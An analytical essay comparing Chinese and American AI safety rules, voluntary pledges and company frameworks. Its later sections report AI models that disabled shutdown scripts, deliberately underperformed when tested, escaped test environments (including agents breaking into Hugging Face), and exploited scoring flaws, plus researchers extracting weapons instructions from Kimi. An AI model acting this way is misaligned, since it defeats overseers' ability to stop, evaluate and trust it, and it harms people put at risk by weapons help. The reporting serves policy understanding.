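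A newer rule covers part of this gap. In April 2026, according to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that phrase. How much the committees will look at dangerous capabilities depends on standards that two state-linked bodies still have to write.

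Downloaded weights are harder to regulate because they come without the developer's filters and regulators don't see the conversations. The 2025 standard requires models that run on a user's device to meet equivalent moderation standards. AI Safety in China notes that this could apply to some open-source models, but that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin, have proposed exempting open-source developers from registration if their releases are non-profit and they publish risk assessments, build in safeguards and fix reported flaws.

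The procedure also does not cover foreign users, since the Measures protect the public in China. They may benefit from the safety training that a company did for its Chinese filing, especially now that the tests cover other languages. But a Chinese company can use different filters in a foreign version of its chatbot, and a foreign company can host an open-weight model without any filters. Approval of a chatbot in China is therefore weak evidence about the developer's model elsewhere.

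The largest gap is in what the tests cover. TC260-003 briefly mentioned severe risks, including deception, self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China found that the drafters removed this passage from the national standard and did not restore it in the final version. NDTV reported in September 2026 that developers have no legal duty to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. In July, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule, and no national standard, even a recommended one, that explicitly addresses the risks of the most capable models.

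A test question about explosives could still come up under another heading, such as terrorism or physical health, and the model would then have to refuse it or give a harmless answer. But this is a content test rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation, and it cannot show whether a determined user could get real help over a long conversation. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers had used its Kimi models to obtain instructions for assassinations and biological weapons. A model could give such instructions and still pass a test that requires 90% of answers to be acceptable.

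Chinese authorities are preparing rules that would address some of these gaps, in addition to the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. A draft cybercrime law would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code, according to NDTV. *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard, adds that China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In preparation, TC260 produced a 90-page study of 11 threats from agents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the study focuses mostly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on what agents may do and ways for people to stop them. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety,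 so it has inside knowledge and some stake in the committee's success.

### "Complete passivity" and the reply

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute think that developers should not wait for these rules. In its report, the institute tells Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and says that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. It argues that the three companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, not their own leadership on safety.

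The criticism is about severe risks, and it is persuasive. Regulators have not yet told companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and a company that does only what regulators require will not run that test. Developers are also likely to be the first to learn what a new model can do. If they wait for a standard, the government has to discover the danger, agree on a rule and enforce it while the model is already in use.

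However, the report uses the same wording for three companies that it describes quite differently elsewhere. It credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research and with measures against threats from internal use, and Alibaba with safety work by both its model team and its security team. It mentions nothing comparable for DeepSeek, but according to Mint, DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development. "Complete" is therefore too strong for Z.ai and Alibaba, and whether it is too strong for DeepSeek depends on how much weight one gives the company's own description.

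The criticism that the review reflects a Western perspective is only partly right. The seven reviewers included Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the institute that ran the review gave all of them a summary of the Chinese rules for each area. It also acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they deal with regulators through other channels. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which reviewer wrote of "complete passivity" or whether Zeng agreed.

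The main reply is that binding rules outlast voluntary promises. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts in unofficial talks with Americans feel that China has built a fairly comprehensive system involving several agencies, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Washington should lead the conversation on AI safety at all. Mint similarly argues that several Chinese safeguards don't depend on voluntary action by companies.

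The Future of Life Institute provides evidence for the claim that Chinese developers answer to the state. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous levels. For some, a pause now depends on what competitors do. A Chinese company cannot weaken the state's filing rules when a rival moves ahead.

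American experts in the talks answered that the United States does have rules, including California's SB 53 and existing consumer protection law. This weakens the contrast between binding rules in China and company promises in the United States, but a company that publishes a safety framework under SB 53 can still change what it promises.

A more basic problem with the reply is that the binding Chinese rules cover mostly content, data and consumer harms. A weakened American promise to test for weapons risks may still lead to more of that testing than a firm Chinese rule on another subject. The durability of Chinese rules therefore supports the claim that developers there reliably handle the risks those rules cover, but not that they handle severe risks.

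Chinese rules can also become weaker before they take effect. The CAC dropped the strict requirement on training data in 2023, and in 2026 it weakened a requirement that a human take over when a user is in crisis. According to The Star, Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in the same article that China does not want strict laws to harm companies' incentives to innovate.

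The state can also be stricter than companies expect. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain self-driving systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. Regulators slowed the approvals for safety reasons, but only after three students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. If a government waits for the first disaster before acting on severe AI risks, it may act too late.

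Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation for the lack of attention to severe risks. He said in September 2026 that Chinese developers may not be able to see the risks American companies report because their own models are not yet powerful enough. He suggested that they might need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks". Xu does not speak for the seven developers, and Huawei sells the computing equipment that faster development would require. His explanation also assumes that a company must build a dangerous model before it can prepare for one, although American developers have published many of their tests and warnings.

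Chinese developers lobby and help write standards, which makes it harder to argue that they only follow government orders. The pledge signatories that helped write the standards on the 31 risks could have argued for keeping the passage on weapons and self-replication, or they could test for those dangers without being told to. No Chinese rule forbids a company from doing more than the filing requires.

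## The view that the difference lies between companies, not countries

Chinese companies may do more than the filing rules require, so how they handle severe risks is partly their own choice. Some analysts therefore look at individual developers. They argue that companies in both countries have made much the same promises, and that each country has developers who neglect safety.

### The argument from similar promises

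Singer (2025) made an early version of this case in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published that January, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He compared two voluntary pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments obtained from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024. He found the promises so similar, with some identical wording, that he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. China often launches a domestic version of an international effort, in the Party's own language, before it joins the international one. In 2023 it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks.

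Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the pledge in Seoul. The pledge's organizers had approached others, and Singer did not take those companies' absence as proof that they weren't interested.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, has described the wider Chinese scene similarly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, he counted around 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety. The host concluded that the two countries' AI communities have similar structures and goals, and that the differences are "comparatively subtle", though he said he had never been to China. Concordia AI helps some of the companies write safety frameworks, so Tse knows them well but also has a stake in how outsiders see them.

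The Future of Life Institute also supports this view. It calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one" because one company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade.

### The two pledges, clause by clause

The policy database AGORA has English copies of both pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The pledges are less alike than Singer's summary suggests.

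| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Companies define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose that point and give examples | Companies set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Companies do not develop or deploy the model | No clause |
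| Transparency | Companies publish a safety framework by the next summit and report on how they carry it out | Companies disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Severe risks | The central subject, but each company decides which risks count | No clause; research covers bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
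| Security | Companies protect unreleased model weights | Companies protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No clause | Companies take "appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese clause on red-teaming does not mention severe threats, although Singer says both groups promised red-teaming to identify them. For large models, the clause gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives reliable medical advice, without testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

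The thresholds differ even more. Under the Seoul text, a company has to say in advance what would be too dangerous, and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has reached that point. In the Chinese text, a "baseline" can be a minimum standard the company sets for itself, and there is no stated consequence for falling below it. Singer recognised this difference. He suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted economic growth from AI and still worried about the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

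The two pledges are closer on transparency, and both give companies a lot of discretion over what they disclose. The Seoul signatories may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and the harm would outweigh the public benefit. The Chinese signatories can meet part of their promise through a service agreement, which few users read.

The Chinese pledge is better suited to its signatories in one respect, because unlike the Seoul text, it mentions open-source releases. The pledge does not define the word "appropriate" in that clause. If it did, the clause could matter a great deal.

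Six of the seven Chinese developers signed the December pledge. ByteDance signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, and MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. Moonshot is not on the list of signatories.

### The 2025 restatement

In July 2025, the pledge reappeared in a slightly longer form under a new organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association had launched that February, during the AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the think tank CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main function as representing China abroad. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its leaders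 have credibly claimed government support, and an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that support in July, but the association's exact relationship with the government remains unclear.

The new text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), left the first five commitments essentially unchanged and added a seventh, on international cooperation. The sixth, on frontier research, changed most. Companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which brings the pledge closer to covering misuse. The framework also dropped the passage on agents and robots, which contained the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the pledge's only reference to anything like loss of control.

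Neither new phrase has a definition. The drafters could have named specific dangers, as CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, did at the session where they presented the text. He warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interpreted his warning as a sign that important Chinese institutions take these risks seriously.

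The preamble also differs between the two languages. The English version says self-discipline helps to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only society's trust (社会信任). The drafters evidently had foreign readers in mind, which fits the association's role as a representative abroad.

Whether any company withdrew is disputed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek and other key companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader commenting below the article called this highly misleading. The reader said that the new text was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

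The published text does not settle the matter, because it presents the association's members as its authors and does not list companies. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories to the December 2024 pledge, up from 17, but lists no signatories for the July text. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it backed away from its promises. Moonshot's absence is clearer, since it was not among the original 17 or the five companies that joined later (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE).

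### Who published what they promised

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Three days before the summit opened, the British government added new signatories to the list. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories, including MiniMax. In total, four companies joined the original 16: the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, the American start-up Magic, and Nvidia.

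METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which companies had published a framework by December 2025:

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai |
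| Other countries | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

Some of the nine American companies were late or did only part of what they had promised. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, reported that most signatories had not fully met the pledge. It named Meta, xAI and France's Mistral. An earlier version of the METR list shows only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia.

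Publishing a framework also does not mean a company will act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 54%, three times the median score.

Still, the Chinese record on this promise is worse. Z.ai had no framework when the Future of Life Institute published its review in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The duty to publish one had a fixed date and did not depend on how good a company's models were, so it would apply even if Z.ai argued that its models trail by several months and that the pledge covers only "frontier AI", which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Z.ai had also signed in Seoul, where its chief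 executive, Zhang Peng, called it "imperative" to prioritise strong safety measures, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments, so they have not broken a promise by not publishing a framework, though they may deserve criticism for it.

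Compliance with the Chinese pledge is much harder to check because the pledge set no deadline and required no particular document. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. Even if all 18 were signatories, four of the 22 signatories disclosed nothing. Concordia AI found that the pledge's website briefly summarised 43 common practices, but called the disclosures "relatively generic" and of little help in learning what any single company does.

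### American companies and the promise to pause

The strongest clause in the Seoul text commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The clause makes no exception for companies whose rivals go ahead with such systems. Several American signatories have since added such an exception to their own policies.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

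Anthropic's change drew particular attention because the company had published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Version 3.0 appeared in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* lists three more revisions by May. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments".

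The institute includes Meta among the companies that weakened their pledges, and one of its reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These American developers now commit less firmly to stopping when they find a danger, but their frameworks cover more risks than before. Google DeepMind added manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

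It is also unclear who inside these companies could order a pause. The institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind has not said which internal body could halt a release independently of its executives.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This could lead them to interpret a weaker pledge more harshly, but anyone can confirm the changes themselves by comparing the old and new policies.

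It is less certain whether they breach the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to "evolve" if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI could say that they did so. But a signatory that may rewrite its limit whenever a competitor exceeds it has given up much of what it promised in the clause.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. By the institute's account of these statements, a pause would happen only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. The American companies' willingness to pause therefore depends partly on the Chinese companies, so it makes little sense on this question to treat each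 company as acting alone.

These changes make the two countries' promises more similar, since the Chinese pledge never included a duty to stop. But they do so by weakening the American promises, whereas Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks. A company can also hold back a model without having promised to, as Z.ai did when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3.

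### What a signature costs

One objection to this view is that signing a voluntary pledge requires almost nothing of a company. Z.ai got publicity in Seoul and has apparently faced no penalty for failing to deliver. Signing also required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, because both already had a framework.

The Seoul pledge did seem to influence some of the other companies. Several published their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and the timing is hard to explain without the pledge's deadline. But all three Chinese signatories missed the deadline. Two of them had joined only days before it.

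Singer replies that a Chinese pledge can carry more weight than a Western one because the state backs it. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the industry alliance that issued the December text. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations that later formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore be agreeing to an early draft of a future regulation.

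That could still happen, but the precedent is limited. The CAC, not the industry ministry, approves chatbots. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still put content and information security first in July 2026. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backs CnAISDA chiefly to have a part in global discussions. Elmgren and colleagues reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025.

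A signature on either pledge is therefore poor evidence of how much safety work a company does, and better evidence of what the company, or the officials who organised the pledge, wanted others to believe.

### The most detailed practices are American

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead on almost every published measure of safety. If nationality made no difference, at least one Chinese company should be among the most careful developers. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies it reviewed, while all five American developers have one.

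American and Chinese developers overlap in the lower part of the institute's overall scores, where xAI ranks below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Z.ai and every American developer except xAI completed the institute's survey on internal safety practices, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond.

The scores have a bias that may affect Chinese companies in particular. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. Most leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models and could make the same complaint. But an open-weight company can still publish a framework, as Meta did when it was best known for its open-weight models, so the bias does not explain why the Chinese companies have none.

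Defenders of the convergence view often point to a Chinese framework for severe risks, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication and deception by AI systems. The two organizations also used it to assess 18 models. Elmgren and colleagues consider this a significant step, but describe China's safety ecosystem as far less mature than the American one. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write such a policy, but not that any of the seven companies follows one.

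Some causes of the gap may lie outside the companies. Asia Society's report notes that limits on computing power can leave laboratories with less for testing and evaluation. Such limits would produce a difference between countries even if Chinese and American managers cared equally about safety. They cannot fully explain the gap, because writing a policy takes little computing power, and Alibaba, which has far more than DeepSeek, has not published a framework either.

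The view that the difference lies between companies therefore holds for the weakest developers but not for the strongest. A full safety framework from Alibaba or Z.ai, with thresholds and a record of tests against them, would support this view more than further signed commitments would.

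## Which risks developers and regulators in each country name first

Without safety frameworks from Chinese developers, a comparison of stated priorities has to put American frameworks next to Chinese pledges, stock-market filings and speeches. These texts have different purposes. A safety framework covers only severe risks, and a company that leaves child safety or fraud out of it may cover them elsewhere, as OpenAI does in its usage policies. The two Chinese pledges are short, discuss *anquan* in general terms and name few risks. In the last column of the table, "guidance" means a text that does not bind companies.

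| Risk | Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Statements by Chinese companies | Chinese state bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | No | Z.ai names it to investors as a legal duty | Binding rules; first among the 31 risks |
| Minors and companions | No | No clause in the pledges | Binding rules since July 2026 |
| Fraud | Only indirectly, through Google DeepMind's section on manipulation | No clause in the pledges | Binding rules on labelling; guidance on scams since 2024 |
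| Data security | Only the protection of model weights | Pledges to protect training and user data | Binding rules |
| Cyber misuse | Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; Anthropic also tests for it | No clause by name in the pledges | Guidance, with its own heading since 2026; a draft law |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Thresholds at all four | Only abuse in unnamed "frontier fields" | Guidance since 2024 |
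| Loss of control | All four, in different forms | "Uncontrollable elements" in the 2024 pledge, gone in 2025; a DeepSeek paper on agents | Guidance since 2024; a speech by Xi Jinping in 2026 |
| Automated AI research | Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Z.ai and Tencent discuss it as a goal | Guidance since 2026 |
| Employment | No | No clause in the pledges | Guidance since 2024, more detailed since 2025 |

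The American companies agree most closely on chemical and biological weapons, which neither Chinese pledge mentions. Chinese state bodies have addressed every risk in the table, but their binding rules cover only those in the first four rows. A Chinese company that takes its priorities from the law would therefore start with content, children, fraud and data.

### Three versions of the Governance Framework

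TC260, the standards committee under the internet regulator, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 1.0 divided risks into two classes, inherent and application, and version 2.0 added a third.

Inherent risks come from the technology, such as bias in training data or leaks of personal data, while application risks come from its use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists examples from version 1.0, including deepfake scams, access to knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs and, at the extreme, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, the drafters would not rule out a future AI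 acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control.

Weapons and loss of control were thus on the list from the start, although Sheehan called the first version very light on such topics in a May 2026 conversation, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* TC260 expanded on both in version 2.0. It warned that extremists might obtain weapons knowledge from models that look up documents, and it proposed that developers keep sensitive material about such weapons out of their training data. For loss of control, it added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in a system's intelligence, a principle of preventing such a loss, and emergency measures such as circuit breakers. It also moved loss of control into a new third class, derivative risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in a television interview that this class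 covers wider effects on society, including those on jobs and ethics (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, reposted by 华侨网, 2026).

Sheehan and Singer point to two other changes in 2025. One was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in one model can spread to all the models built on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions. The only countermeasure was more assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The other change was that version 2.0 predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, while version 1.0 had a vague phrase about changing views on employment.

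TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's level depends on how people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The levels grade individual systems but do not rank types of risk, such as weapons and job losses, by priority. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that when he asked people involved in the framework about the new safety material, they told him it was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

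Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC among the framework's drafters, along with research institutes and companies. The most important change is in how the framework treats loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that act against their instructions among the inherent risks, in the same group as models that make things up. Such a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's orders.

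TC260 supports this with examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Escape from human control in the broader sense remains a derivative risk, but the drafters now treat part of their 2024 scenario about future AI as a fault of existing models.

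TC260 now gives agents and robots their own headings among the application risks. For agents, it lists excessive permissions, hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. A third new heading covers both misuse and loss of control in cyberattacks, since it includes attacks that people tell AI in plain language to carry out and attacks that agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 discusses automated AI research in the preface, where it sees signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control its direction.

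In the interview that 华侨网 reposted, Wen linked the new focus to a change in models, which he said had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He also expects regulators to use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies, although it is not mandatory.

The framework remains much broader than any American company's. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean column in OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, as well as threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also counts foreign export controls on chips and software among the inherent safety risks of AI. In the framework's opening principles, it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and a few lines later calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks.

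### CAICT's ranking

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a ranking of AI risks in a report on 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked the risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems get high priority, though CAICT gave no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do limited harm. Loss of control over highly advanced AI gets medium to low priority because CAICT considered the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

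The ranking has some official weight. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the ranking's four authors are affiliated with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, CAICT and the industry alliance behind the December 2024 pledge. They followed foreign research on attacks against models and listed failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks, so the low ranking was not due to ignorance of the debate abroad.

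CAICT's method lowers the ranking of loss of control. It counts a technology's immaturity separately from low likelihood, which partly counts the same fact twice, because a technology that does not exist yet cannot cause harm soon. CAICT also put loss of control in the same category as AI becoming self-aware, which makes both seem remote. But a system can ignore a shutdown command without being self-aware, and version 3.0 of TC260's Governance Framework describes models that have done so.

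A government could reasonably put a likely, moderate harm ahead of an unlikely disaster if it would have time to react to the disaster. CAICT did not defend the assumption that there would be time, at least in AI Safety in China's account. CAICT also estimated likelihood before the incidents of 2026, so the same method might give a different result now.

The report does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had warned about them four months earlier. AI Safety in China found much more attention to cyber misuse, including tests of 15 coding models. CAICT observed that foreign test suites tend to emphasise malicious intent and the risks of the most capable models, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

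### Xi's speech and the regulators' warnings

Until the end of 2025, experts in China raised these risks more than political leaders did. In November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts warned of threats to human survival in a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. AI Safety in China noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety.

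In July 2026, Xi Jinping made safety one of the four main parts of his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said he wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Xi also used the term "loss of control" (失控), apparently for the first time about AI in particular. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

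Specialists disagree about what he meant. In DigiChina's *Forum* commentaries on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies takes him to mean AI systems that misbehave, but she doubts Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI with goals of its own. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" in a wider sense that included preserving human judgement and power.

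Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives more weight to where the passage came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in passing, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks they saw the safety of China's underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and that this changed as the gap narrowed. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects practical consequences, including more testing of capabilities before release.

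Chinese regulators' statements support the more technical interpretation, at least for the regulators themselves. In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of the Reuters report, describes both warnings, which concern model behaviour rather than political speech. Also in September, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged risks from AI in biology.

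Another official, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre, named more familiar problems when he discussed what companies should test. He said China urgently needed regular, professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Testing safeguards could include tests for severe misuse, but he did not say so.

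Other parts of the Chinese state worried more about American AI. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The next day, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" after American executives called for slower AI development. China Daily, a state newspaper, called their proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. One day later, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

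A government can believe that AI may escape control and still suspect that a rival's plan to slow AI development serves the rival's interests. An official's hostility to an American proposal is therefore poor evidence that the official dismisses the risk.

### What company leaders have said

Chinese company leaders have said less about severe risks than their government has. Xiao writes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and have emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao covers both men in one sentence and quotes neither, so readers can conclude that they now talk about safety in public, but not that either puts weapons or loss of control ahead of other risks.

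*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Liang also co-wrote a DeepSeek paper that calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". This is more specific, and it comes from the head of a company that has published little about severe risks. However, "untrustworthy" can describe an agent that deceives its users or one that often makes mistakes, and only the first is close to loss of control. In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from exploiting flaws in how developers score them, which suggests that the company treats misbehaving agents as an engineering problem. The newsletter also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

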